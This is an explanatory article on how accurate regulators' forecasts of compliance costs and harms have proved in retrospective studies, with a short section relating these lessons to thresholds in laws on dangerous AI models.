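# How accurate are regulators' forecasts of technology harms and compliance costs?

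## What regulators forecast and how the forecasts are scored

Before a government agency adopts a rule on air pollution, workplace hazards or car safety, it often has to publish a forecast of what the rule will cost and how much harm it will prevent. This forecast appears in a regulatory impact assessment (American agencies write "analysis"). Its figures are ex ante estimates, made before the rule takes effect. Some years later, someone, usually an independent researcher, may produce an ex post estimate of what actually happened. A retrospective study compares the two estimates for the same rule. Most of the available studies cover American environmental and safety rules. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because legislators who believe some models could be dangerous now impose duties on the developers of those models. In doing so, legislators also predict costs and harms, with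 far less experience to draw on.

### What an impact assessment contains

The United States was the first country to formally require regulatory impact assessments. In 1981, the Reagan administration ordered agencies to attach one to every "major" proposed rule (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*). Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, replaced the 1981 order and still governs the process. An agency with a qualifying rule must send the White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, an assessment of the expected costs and benefits of the rule and of reasonable alternatives, including alternatives to regulation. It must quantify the costs and benefits "to the extent feasible".

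In principle, the costs of a regulation include lost productivity and employment, but assessments usually cover less. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, report in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that assessments always include capital and operating expenditure, rarely include the government's own spending on monitoring and enforcement, and leave out disrupted production and discouraged investment. Later researchers therefore mainly score forecasts of compliance cost, meaning what regulated parties spend to meet the rule. Even a perfect forecast of compliance cost can omit much of what the rule costs the economy.

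Agencies estimate benefits even less consistently than costs. Harrington and Morgenstern cite a review by Robert Hahn and colleagues of 48 American assessments from 1996 to 1999, in which 90 percent put a money value on costs, 50 percent put one on benefits, and 29 percent calculated the net benefit. Researchers can't check a forecast that an agency never quantified, so there is bound to be more evidence on the accuracy of cost forecasts than of benefit forecasts.

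Agencies must prepare the full assessment when a planned rule is likely to change the economy by at least $100 million a year, or could do material harm to a sector, jobs, health or the environment. The economic effect can be a cost, a benefit or a transfer of public money. The Biden administration raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* gives that figure. An order by President Trump has since revived the $100 million category, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute noted in *The week in regulations* (2026). OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) used the lower figure in May 2026.

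OMB, the budget office that houses OIRA, reported in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* that agencies had issued 113,798 final rules since 1981. About one in a hundred (1,119) counted as major, and only 190 of those had estimated costs or benefits above $100 million a year for the private sector or for state and local governments. As far as OMB knew, no one had ever compared the estimates for most of those rules with what happened, and no general law required agencies to do so.

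*2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump kept Executive Order 12866 and extended it to the previously exempt independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary functions. But an October 2025 OIRA memorandum encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact assessments. It also lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom" (*Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). Repeals justified in these ways will leave future researchers few forecasts to score.

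The European Commission prepares an impact assessment for proposals that it expects to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft. British departments write a regulatory impact assessment before a measure comes into force. Under the government's *Supplementary Guide* on the subject, they commonly follow it with a post-implementation review three to five years after the measure takes effect.

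### Two sums and an invisible baseline

Underneath the detail, an assessment rests on two pieces of arithmetic:

Total cost = cost per unit × number of units

Benefit = harm expected without the rule − harm expected with it

Total cost is the cost per unit, such as a factory, a vehicle or an acre of farmland, multiplied by the number of units. Errors in the two parts can therefore compound or cancel. If the true cost per factory and the true number of factories are both 25 percent above the forecast, the true total is 56 percent above it, since 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. If one part is twice its forecast and the other is half, the forecast of the total is exactly right.

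The estimated benefit is also sensitive to error because it is the difference between two forecasts. An agency might expect 1,000 deaths a year without a rule and 900 with it, a benefit of 100 lives. If the true figure without the rule was 950 and the other forecast was right, the agency overstated deaths without the rule by only about 5 percent but overstated the benefit by a factor of two.

A forecast's score depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. When an agency writes its assessment, both the world with the rule and the world without it are hypothetical. Once the rule is in force, researchers can observe its results, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without it. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that an ex post estimate is therefore also partly a model, and that the choice of baseline is to some degree arbitrary. The term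 "actual cost", which is common in this literature, overstates the certainty of these estimates.

Electronic fuel injection in cars shows how hard it is to attribute a cost to one regulation. The technology spread from a few high-performance models to nearly all American cars during the 1980s. It cut emissions, saved fuel and improved engines. Harrington and Morgenstern ask a question that can't be settled from invoices: how much of its cost belongs to the Clean Air Act of 1970, how much to the fuel economy rules of the same period, and how much to competition that would have spread the technology anyway.

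Sometimes an analyst has to assume a number. When OMB valued the 1993 air bag rule, it assumed that the market would have produced half of the costs and benefits of air bags without the rule, so it credited the rule with $4 billion a year in benefits and $3 billion in costs. Had OMB assumed three quarters, the rule would have looked half as important, with $2 billion in benefits and $1.5 billion in costs, though the ratio of benefits to costs would have been the same.

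A baseline describes what would happen without the rule, which can differ from the level measured just before the rule starts. If injuries are already falling by 5 percent a year, 1,000 injuries would fall to about 600 in ten years with no rule. The British guide uses "baseline" for the level measured before the rule and "counterfactual" for what would happen without it.

Something similar seems to have happened with the American ergonomics rule of 2000, which was meant to reduce strains and similar workplace injuries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) predicted that ten years of compliance would reduce such injuries from 647,344 to 517,344. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect, yet by 2003 the count had fallen to 435,180, about 82,000 below the forecast with the rule in force. OMB suggested that employers already had strong reasons to prevent injuries,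 since they bear the costs of compensation and lost output. The comparison is imperfect because OSHA also changed how employers record injuries in 2002. Still, this is about as close as anyone gets to observing a baseline, and it was possible only because the rule never took effect.

### One rule, several verdicts

Even with an agreed baseline, people can disagree about whether a forecast was right. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical pollution rule. The agency expects the rule to cover 100 plants, each emitting 100 units a day, and to cut each plant's emissions to 25 units a day at a cost of $200,000 per plant. In total, it forecasts a cut of 7,500 units a day for $20 million, or about $2,667 per unit of daily emissions removed. The table shows the forecast and five possible outcomes.

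| | Forecast | Cheaper controls | More plants | Cleaner plants at the start | Weak compliance | Several errors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Daily emissions per plant after | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
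| Total cost | $20m | $10m | $30m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Total daily reduction | 7,500 | 7,500 | 11,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Most people who complain that regulators exaggerate costs have the "cheaper controls" column in mind. In the last column, the total is $20 million, as the agency forecast, but it is split among 200 plants that pay $100,000 each, so the agency overestimated the cost per plant by a factor of two. The plants were also cleaner to begin with than the agency had assumed, so the rule removes only 5,000 units of pollution a day. The agency therefore underestimated the cost per unit, which is $4,000 instead of $2,667.

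An industry association and an environmental group could each quote a true figure from that column and reach opposite conclusions about the agency. Cost per unit of pollution reduced is the better guide to whether the rule was worth having, because it relates the spending to its result. A retrospective study that reports only total cost will miss this problem.

### The 25 percent convention

Researchers need a cut-off to classify forecasts as accurate or inaccurate. Harrington and colleagues made a qualitative comparison because the studies they had collected differed too much for a strictly quantitative one. They called an estimate accurate if the ex post figure fell inside the agency's own range of error or, if the agency had given a single number, within 25 percent of it. Later work at Resources for the Future used the same margin, judging by the results reported in the Cato Institute's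 *Presume Much*, and most retrospective studies now follow it.

The 25 percent margin is arbitrary, since no statistical principle favours it over 20 or 40 percent. When an error is close to the margin, whether the forecast counts as accurate can depend on a detail of method, such as whether the error is measured against the forecast or the outcome. If the forecast is $20 million and the outcome is $15.5 million, the outcome is 22.5 percent below the forecast, so the forecast counts as accurate. Measured against the outcome, the forecast is 29 percent too high, which is outside the margin.

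Allowing ranges also gives regulators an odd incentive to be vague, because a wider range is more likely to be scored as accurate. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that new air quality standards for ozone and fine particles would cost $10 billion to $22 billion a year. Any later estimate of the actual cost within that range would make the forecast accurate. If the agency had published only the midpoint, $16 billion, the later estimate would have had to fall between $12 billion and $20 billion.

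A tally of verdicts also omits the size of the errors. A rule that costs ten times its forecast counts the same as one that costs 30 percent more than forecast, though the first may matter more than the rest of the sample.

### Bias, accuracy and calibration

Inaccuracy, bias and poor calibration are separate faults, though critics often treat the first two as the same. For example, two agencies might each forecast a cost of $100 million for each of ten rules and, for every rule, a 90 percent chance that the cost will stay below $120 million.

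At the first agency, five rules forecast to cost $100 million each end up costing $60 million, and five end up costing $140 million. The errors average zero, so the forecasts are unbiased, meaning they don't tend to err in one direction. But each forecast is off by 40 percent, so none passes the 25 percent accuracy test. At the second agency, all ten rules have the same forecast but cost $80 million each. Its forecasts are accurate by the 25 percent test but biased, because every one is too high.

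Calibration concerns the stated probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90 percent chance happen about nine times in ten. The first agency's costs stayed under $120 million in only five cases of ten. If the rules were independent of one another, a forecaster whose 90 percent was sound would do that badly less than one time in 500, so the agency was plainly overconfident. The second agency's costs stayed under the line all ten times, which would happen about a third of the time even with perfect calibration. Ten rules are enough to expose the first agency but cannot tell us much about the second. (Scoring rules, which reduce a record of this kind to a single number, belong with the methods of structured forecasting.)

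If the forecast gave only the $100 million figure, without the 90 percent probability, its bias and accuracy could still be measured. Its calibration could not, because a point estimate contains no probability to compare with a frequency. A range allows calibration to be measured only if the agency says how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. Impact assessments usually give no such probabilities. OMB (2003) asked agencies for formal probability analysis only for rules with effects above a billion dollars. OMB revised that guidance in 2023 but reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The retrospective studies can therefore measure the bias and accuracy of regulators' forecasts, but they provide very little evidence about calibration.

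### Why a threshold is a forecast

That last gap matters a lot for laws on dangerous AI capabilities, because the harms may be improbable and very large, and a single best guess describes such a risk poorly. These laws need a threshold at which duties begin. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a given probability and size of harm.

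Training computation can be measured, and capabilities can be tested at least roughly, but a threshold based on either one depends on a forecast of harm. A legislature that picks a compute threshold is predicting that models above it are markedly more likely to cause harm than models below it, and that this will stay true while the law is in force. A legislature that picks a capability threshold is predicting that performance in a test carries over to use in the world, and that someone would then use the capability to do damage. In both cases legislators make the forecast once, usually without writing it down, and the law then applies it to every model. A risk threshold makes the forecast explicit but requires a new one for each model.

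The baseline problem applies here too. If developers would have adopted some precautions without a law, as carmakers would have fitted some air bags, the law's benefit is only the harm it prevents beyond what those precautions would have prevented.

American regulators already use a threshold of this kind. Under Executive Order 12866, an agency must prepare a full impact assessment when its rule is likely to have an effect of at least $100 million a year, so someone has to predict the size of the effect before the assessment exists.

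## How compliance cost estimates compare with actual costs

In the main reviews of retrospective studies, agencies overestimated the cost of complying with their rules more often than they underestimated it. By contrast, stadiums, motorways and weapons often cost far more than officials forecast. However, the reviews of regulation are small and cover many of the same rules, and researchers found no tendency to overestimate in American federal agencies' estimates of cost per unit. Most estimates could also be too high for a statistical reason, even if agencies were unbiased.

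### The tallies

The consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett made the first such comparison for EPA in 1980. They compared EPA's forecasts of capital spending from 1974 to 1977 under five pollution rules with what companies spent. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reports that EPA's forecast was too high for three of the five. Harrington and colleagues report that the forecasts ranged from 26 percent below reported spending to 156 percent above it, but they doubt the comparison because its census data did not separate one rule's costs from another's.

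In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of Congress, examined OSHA's workplace rules. Simpson counts eight rules in its study, issued between 1974 and 1989, and finds that OSHA overestimated the cost in every case for which OTA gave figures. In two industries, firms may even have saved money by complying. Harrington and colleagues used the same material but scored OSHA's forecast for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, as accurate, though the actual cost was slightly higher.

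Most later work builds on the review by Harrington and colleagues, who consulted more than 50 experts and found 25 rules with both an agency forecast and a reasonably detailed ex post estimate. In the 1999 working paper, agencies overestimated total cost for 12 rules, underestimated it for two and were accurate for five. The researchers could not determine whether the other six forecasts were accurate. The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, but that is the figure for cost per unit. The 2000 journal version reports 14 overestimates and three underestimates among 28 rules. Simpson's summary of that version gives 15 overestimates and 11 accurate forecasts, which together with the three underestimates make 29 rules. Some of those 11 are probably rules whose total cost the researchers could not determine.

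OMB's 2005 report, which covered 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996, has the most balanced results. Simpson counts 40 rules with comparable cost figures, and OMB rated the forecasts too high for 16 of them, too low for 12 and accurate for 12.

The European reviews, which Simpson also summarises, cover even fewer rules. MacLeod and colleagues (2006) applied the 25 percent margin to eight British rules and found five forecasts too high, two too low and one accurate. Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) found that forecasts for four EU environmental directives were at least double the later estimates, while the forecast for a fifth directive was about right. They also compared 1989 forecasts for eight Dutch environmental regulations with later figures from the public health institute RIVM. Five of these forecasts were too high, but only one was as much as double the later figure. The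 eight forecasts totalled slightly over €12 billion, 13 percent more than the later total. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute the small gap to good Dutch statistics.

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) brings together nine new case studies that Resources for the Future has since commissioned. They include 12 comparisons of forecast and actual costs. The forecast was too high in ten and too low in two.

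In their working paper *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) applied a stricter standard of evidence, including only peer-reviewed studies. They found 28 studies covering 13 EPA rules, but could compare total cost with the forecast for only three of the rules. They declined to conclude that EPA tends to overestimate or underestimate costs. The 2023 journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, covers the same number of studies and rules. The studies in the working paper all date from 2000 to 2018, so the evidence is fairly old even though the review is recent.

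| Review | What the review scored | Too high | Accurate | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 | Capital spending, 5 rules | 3 | 2 accurate or too low | |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Cost of OSHA rules, 8 rules | All with figures | | |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | Total cost, 25 rules (6 unclear) | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Total cost, 28 rules | 14 | 11 accurate or unclear | 3 |
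| OMB, 2005 | Cost, 40 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | Cost, 8 British rules | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | Cost, 5 EU directives | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dutch data in the same report | Cost, 8 regulations | 5 | 3 accurate or too low | |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | Cost, 12 comparisons | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | Total cost, 3 rules | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | Cost per unit, 8 rules (2 unclear) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

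Adding these rows together would count some rules more than once, and this overlap is part of why the reviews agree. Harrington and colleagues included all the comparisons from the Office of Technology Assessment's review, and OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Another 13 of OMB's 18 EPA rules are pesticide restrictions from a single researcher's work.

Morgenstern's ten overestimates also come from only three studies. Five are for household appliance efficiency standards, which one team studied together. Four come from one study of a federal loan programme for sewage works, counted once for each of four states. Counting each study once gives three overestimates and two underestimates. The loan programme is also a doubtful case, because its cost measure came from the plants' own loan requests and Morgenstern acknowledges that plants may have had strategic reasons for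 what they requested.

The errors can be very large in either direction. According to OMB's report, the Department of Energy overestimated costs for two classes of room air conditioner by factors of 6.2 and 7.3. EPA's error went the other way for its renewable fuel standard, which required fuel suppliers to use set amounts of biofuel. In 2013 the price of the credits that suppliers used to comply rose to as much as 15 times EPA's cost estimate. The researchers treated that price as an upper bound on the cost, and speculation probably accounted for some of it, but average prices were also well above the forecast.

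### Cost per unit and total cost

Harrington and colleagues scored three forecasts for each rule: how much pollution or exposure it would remove, the cost per unit removed (or per acre or vehicle, where that made more sense) and the total cost. The table below counts their rule-by-rule verdicts in the 1999 paper. Each cell gives the number of forecasts that were too high, accurate and too low, in that order, with unclear cases in brackets.

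| Agency | Rules | Quantity removed | Cost per unit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 10 | 4, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 1 (2) |
| OSHA | 8 | 5, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| State and foreign agencies | 7 | 0, 2, 3 (2) | 6, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 (4) |
| All | 25 | 9, 10, 4 (2) | 12, 7, 6 | 12, 5, 2 (6) |

(The paper's text mentions four accurate unit-cost forecasts by EPA, but the appendix lists three.)

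Six of the unit-cost forecasts by EPA and OSHA were too high, six were accurate and six were too low, so there is no sign here that federal agencies overestimated the cost of removing a unit of pollution. They did tend to overestimate how much pollution they would remove, with nine quantity forecasts too high and only one too low, and this explains much of the excess in their total-cost forecasts. State and foreign agencies, by contrast, overestimated unit cost for six of seven rules but never overestimated the quantity.

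A rule can cost less than the agency forecast because firms found a cheaper way to comply or because some firms ignored it. In the second case the public also gets less of the intended benefit, so the lower cost doesn't show that regulation is cheaper than regulators think. Harrington and colleagues mark four of the 12 overestimates of total cost as cases in which compliance differed substantially from what the agency had expected. In one of them, OSHA's coke oven rule of the 1970s, spending fell far below the forecast largely because many firms did not fully comply.

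Reviewers can reach opposite but defensible conclusions about the same rule. Harrington and colleagues classify OSHA's cost estimates for its coke oven and lead rules as overestimates because firms spent less in total than OSHA had predicted. OMB classifies both as underestimates because it assessed the engineering controls that OSHA had expected firms to install, which turned out not to be feasible.

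Harrington and colleagues also checked whether forecasts improved over time. For all five federal rules in the sample that predate the 1981 order, the total-cost forecasts were too high. For the 13 later rules, five forecasts were too high, four were accurate, two were too low and two were unclear. Unit-cost forecasts showed no clear improvement. I would not read much into the total-cost trend, because the early group has only five rules, all from OSHA.

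### Regulators' estimates and industry's

People believe that regulators exaggerate costs partly because of estimates that regulators did not make. The best-known example is the American programme of tradable sulphur dioxide permits, which began with a 1990 law. Early estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for about $75 a ton in 1997 and about $150 by the start of 1999. Harrington and colleagues note that people cite this gap as proof of government overestimates, although the $1,500 figure came from industry.

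In The American Prospect in 1997, Goodstein and Hodges reported a dozen comparisons of forecast and actual costs, and the forecast was too high in every one. They blamed government and academic economists as well as lobbyists. In Hodges's own paper on the 12 cases, 11 forecasts were more than double the later cost, but Simpson points out that the paper focused on industry's estimates. Harrington and colleagues add that some of the comparisons were between an early forecast and a later forecast rather than an observed outcome.

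A fairer test compares industry's and the regulator's forecasts for the same rules. In the 1980 study by Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, industry overestimated capital costs in four cases out of five and EPA did so in three, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Anderson and Sherwood (2002) compared forecast and actual price increases for six fuel rules and 11 vehicle emission standards. EPA's forecasts were mostly too high, but they tended to be closer to the actual increases than industry's. Industry's estimate is therefore usually the highest, followed by the agency's and then the actual cost, though there are many exceptions.

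Firms do not always have an incentive to exaggerate compliance costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a model by Kwerel (1977) in which firms understate their costs if they expect a charge on pollution and overstate them if they expect tradable permits. A firm may also welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. DuPont owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share.

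Critics who think regulators underestimate costs often mean the wider costs that impact assessments leave out. Harrington and colleagues cite models in which regulation's long-run cost to society is 30 to 50 percent higher than direct compliance spending. If those models are right, an agency could overestimate compliance costs by 25 percent and still understate what its rules cost the economy. However, no one has tested the models against real outcomes.

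### How most estimates can be too high without bias

Simpson objects that the two usual measures, the share of forecasts that were too high and the average ratio of forecast to actual cost, do not test for bias. An unbiased forecast equals the average of the possible outcomes. If a few outcomes are extremely expensive, they pull that average, and therefore the unbiased forecast, above the typical outcome.

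Suppose an agency issues ten rules. Nine will cost $70 million each and one will cost $370 million, but the agency can't tell in advance which one. The average is $100 million, so the agency forecasts $100 million for each rule. Nine of the forecasts will be too high and one will be too low, but the total forecast of $1 billion will be right.

One reason to expect costs to follow this pattern is that total cost is a product of two parts, so it becomes very large when both are high. In Simpson's simple example, each part is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The average product is 0.25, but the median is only about 0.19. About 60 percent of outcomes fall below the average, so an unbiased forecaster, who predicts the average, would overestimate costs that often.

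The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading, because it can exceed 1 even when forecasts are unbiased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts 100, which is unbiased. The ratio is 2 if the cost is 50 and 0.67 if it is 150, so the average is 1.33, which looks like a 33 percent overestimate. This happens because dividing by a small number raises the ratio more than dividing by a large number lowers it (an instance of Jensen's inequality). If the actual cost is close to zero, the ratio can be very large. Dividing actual cost by the forecast instead removes the problem in this example, since the ratios are then 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

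In Simpson's simple case of skewed costs, with the 25 percent margin applied, overestimates would outnumber underestimates by about three to two. OMB's count of 16 overestimates to 12 underestimates is consistent with that ratio. Harrington and colleagues' count of 12 to 2 fits less well. If the rules were independent, an unbiased forecaster facing that much skew would overestimate at least that often less than one time in 20. More strongly skewed costs would make the result less surprising, so it does not refute Simpson. But skewness can't be the whole explanation for the federal agencies, given how often they also overestimated the quantity of pollution or exposure removed.

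Simpson's alternative is to fit a line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

Forecast = α + β × actual cost + error

If forecasts are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1. Simpson found only 18 rules with usable figures for total cost: eight Dutch, six American, three British and one Canadian. The estimates were −0.092 for α (standard error 0.132) and 0.948 for β (standard error 0.084). Both are within one standard error of the values expected without bias, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis of no bias.

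The standard test of forecasts predicts the outcome from the forecast, the reverse of Simpson's regression, because the error in a good forecast should be unrelated to the forecast itself. Simpson's published figures imply a slope of about 0.94 for the standard test (the R² of 0.889 divided by Simpson's slope of 0.948). That is also within one standard error of 1, so the conclusion still holds.

This conclusion is still weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so a meaningful bias in either direction remains possible. Eight of the 18 rules come from the Dutch data, which Simpson describes as unusually accurate, and only one is an EPA rule. Simpson calls the 18 a convenience sample and suspects that agencies analysed these rules more carefully than most. *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), the published version, warns in its abstract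 against treating a failure to reject the hypothesis as a strong argument for accepting it.

Individual estimates in the sample were sometimes far off. The ratio of forecast to actual cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, so the lowest forecast was about a fifth of the actual cost and the highest was about 11 times the actual cost. If a legislator had halved every official estimate to correct for bias, the first forecast would have fallen to about a tenth of the actual cost, and the second would still have been more than five times the actual cost.

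### Which rules get checked

A tally shows how accurate regulators are in general only if the rules in it are typical, and researchers have had little control over which rules they could study. Fraas and colleagues report that every American administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to reassess existing rules, but that these reviews rarely compare actual costs and benefits with the original analysis. Agencies have little reason to volunteer for such comparisons, because a retrospective study takes staff time and may embarrass the people who made the forecast.

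*Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*, by Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, describes four case studies in which the agency's economists tried to assess the actual costs of five rules. EPA (2014) acknowledged that the assessments were difficult to conduct. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Harrington and colleagues could not find detailed evidence for particular rules, even though several experts they consulted were sure it existed.

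Researchers therefore study the rules for which data are available. Of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, 14 concern just two emissions trading programmes for power plants, an industry that reports detailed figures for individual plants. Rules that use trading or charges are also easier to study because they produce a visible price, and economists tend to like them. Such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation but made up eight of the 25 rules in Harrington and colleagues' working paper.

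Agencies overestimated unit cost for seven of those eight market-based rules. Without those rules, 17 unit-cost forecasts remain, of which five were too high, six were accurate and six were too low, so the apparent tendency to overestimate unit cost disappears. The tendency to overestimate total cost persists, with eight forecasts too high and two too low.

The results also depend on which rules and forecasts a review includes. Harrington and colleagues reviewed environmental and workplace rules, so they left out the American rule requiring a third, high-mounted brake light on cars, which cost about twice as much as forecast. For CFCs, they assessed a 1986 forecast that was too high rather than a more accurate revision from 1988, because the earlier forecast had the most influence on the American decision to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting those chemicals.

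Morgenstern describes an attempt to avoid this kind of selection. Resources for the Future first planned to study entire classes of rules, such as all the air toxics standards issued under one section of the Clean Air Act, but the data were not good enough. It instead held two competitions for proposals and chose among them partly for originality, which is a poor way to draw a representative sample.

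Researchers can compare forecast costs with actual costs only for rules that agencies issued, which probably hides some overestimates. Agencies are more likely to abandon a rule that looks expensive, so a rule is less likely to be issued if its costs were overestimated than if they were underestimated. This should raise the share of underestimates among issued rules, yet researchers still find mostly overestimates.

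Most of the rules in these reviews required firms to install equipment, replace a chemical or redesign a product, whereas AI rules may require a developer to test a model, document the results and secure the model against theft. The reviews therefore don't support a standard correction to the forecast cost of such duties. The warning about industry estimates probably applies better to AI, since AI companies have similar reasons to influence the rules they will face. The renewable fuel standard may be the closest parallel for a duty that relies on immature methods of testing or control. EPA expected large volumes of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but the industry never produced them on a commercial scale, and EPA had to lower the required amounts.

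## Where cost estimates go wrong

An American agency estimates a rule's cost in stages. It collects data, picks a technology that firms could use to comply, projects what would happen without the rule, publishes a proposal and revises it after public comment. Errors can enter at every stage, and most of those that researchers have traced to the procedure itself push the estimate up. EPA's estimate for the renewable fuel standard, however, was one of the worst underestimates on record, because the agency misjudged future fuel prices, the progress of a new technology and how much ethanol cars could use.

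### Data from the regulated industry

Firms know more than the regulating agency about their own options, and they supply most of its cost data, directly or indirectly. Harrington and colleagues report that EPA sought the cooperation of the industry's main trade association for a rule on pulp and paper mills. EPA also pays contractors to do many of its cost studies, and the contractors hire industry experts, who are often former employees of the regulated firms. An agency's estimates can therefore reflect the industry's bias even if the agency distrusts the industry's published figures.

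A firm can overestimate the cost of complying with a rule without intending to mislead. Before the rule is final, the firm has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting it, so it may quote the price of off-the-shelf equipment. In 1994 the car industry estimated that California's low-emission standard would add $788 to the cost of a car, while the state regulator estimated $114. The regulator's 1998 survey found an actual cost of $83.

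### Proving that a rule is feasible

Many American pollution laws require the regulating agency to base its limits on the "best available" technology or a similar standard. To defend such a limit in court, the agency has to point to equipment that already works somewhere, and it bases its cost estimate on that equipment. But firms can usually meet the limit however they like, and they will buy that equipment only if they can find nothing cheaper. Even if the agency prices the equipment perfectly, its estimate will therefore be close to the maximum cost of compliance.

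EPA has sometimes misjudged how industries would comply with its rules. For its 2004 rule on paint fumes from car factories, it assumed that most plants would first install expensive equipment to clean their exhaust air, even though it had calculated that reformulating the paint would be the cheapest way to comply. Most plants reformulated the paint. When EPA estimated the cost of its 2001 limit on arsenic in drinking water, it left out an iron-based filter material because the material was still in pilot trials, but water suppliers later used it widely.

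Some officials deliberately estimate the maximum cost. Staff in EPA's industrial wastewater division told Harrington and colleagues that they normally try to give an upper bound, since an underestimate can weaken a rule in court. An upper bound makes sense when a judge must decide whether an industry can bear the cost, but weighing costs against benefits requires the average. Agencies often use one figure for both. Harrington and colleagues suggest that agencies publish a best estimate alongside the upper bound.

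### What firms did instead

Fraas and colleagues give the most detailed account of why forecasts and outcomes differ. They scored the 28 studies in their review on the quality of data and method, then reread them to classify the causes of error, in several cases alongside EPA's original analysis. For 10 of the 13 rules (77 percent), firms complied in ways EPA had not expected. The paper's abstract gives "nearly 70 percent", which probably refers to the nine rules for which the researchers could also suggest a reason.

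The table shows how many rules each cause affected. Most rules were affected by several. The last column shows how the example alone would have affected EPA's cost estimate.

| Cause | Rules | Example | EPA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baseline | 8 | 18 pulp mills closed for unrelated reasons; EPA expected 9 | Too high |
| Innovation misjudged | 6 | Fuel from grasses and farm waste stayed scarce | Too low |
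| Rule changed later | 4 | Treaty amendments sped up the CFC phase-out | Too low |
| Engineering models that ignored behaviour | 4 | Railways rebuilt 6 percent of long-distance engines; EPA expected most | Unclear |
| Industry structure ignored | 3 | Carmakers ordered new paint for all their plants at once | Too high |
| Transition problems ignored | 3 | New crop diseases slowed strawberry growers' switch from a banned pesticide | Too low |
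| Flexibility ignored | 2 | A quarter of pulp mills met one mill-wide limit instead of a limit for each unit | Too high |
| No reason found | 9 | Power plants chose different nitrogen oxide controls | Unclear |

Firms in competitive markets tended to choose methods that needed less equipment than EPA had assumed. Electric utilities whose prices are set by state regulators tended to choose methods that needed more, because they can recover the cost of equipment from their customers. For one nitrogen oxide programme, EPA expected a relatively cheap control to make up two thirds of installed capacity, but it made up less than 10 percent, and a more capital-intensive control was the most common.

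A rule's cost can match the estimate even when the method of compliance was unexpected. Fraas and colleagues could infer from the change of method whether EPA's cost estimate was too high or too low for only three rules. It was too high for two and too low for the third. The table also counts how often each cause appeared, not how much money it accounted for. Causes that are easy to see in plant records, such as closures, will appear more often than causes researchers have no data on.

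### The world without the rule

The best-known baseline error was in forecasts of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments. Railway deregulation made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the western United States to power plants in the east. This and other changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law. Forecasters missed those reductions, so their estimates included the cost of removing pollution that would have disappeared anyway.

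OSHA has overestimated compliance costs by overstating the problem a rule had to fix. For the 1972 asbestos standard, its consultant assumed that workers' exposure was much higher than it was, which roughly doubled the cost estimate. For the cotton dust standard, OSHA overestimated the number of plants and workers affected. Errors like these also inflate the forecast benefit, since the rule has less harm to remove than the forecast assumed.

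All the baseline errors that Harrington and colleagues identified made the cost forecast too high, but some later baseline errors made it too low. When EPA estimated the cost of its 1998 locomotive standards, it assumed constant fuel prices, but actual prices over the next decade were more than double its figure. For renewable fuel, it assumed that by 2022 the wholesale price of petrol would be almost twice that of ethanol per gallon, which made an ethanol requirement appear to save money. But the two prices stayed close together. EPA relied on a single forecast of energy prices, although the government's energy statisticians also published a high one and a low one.

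### Public comment and late changes

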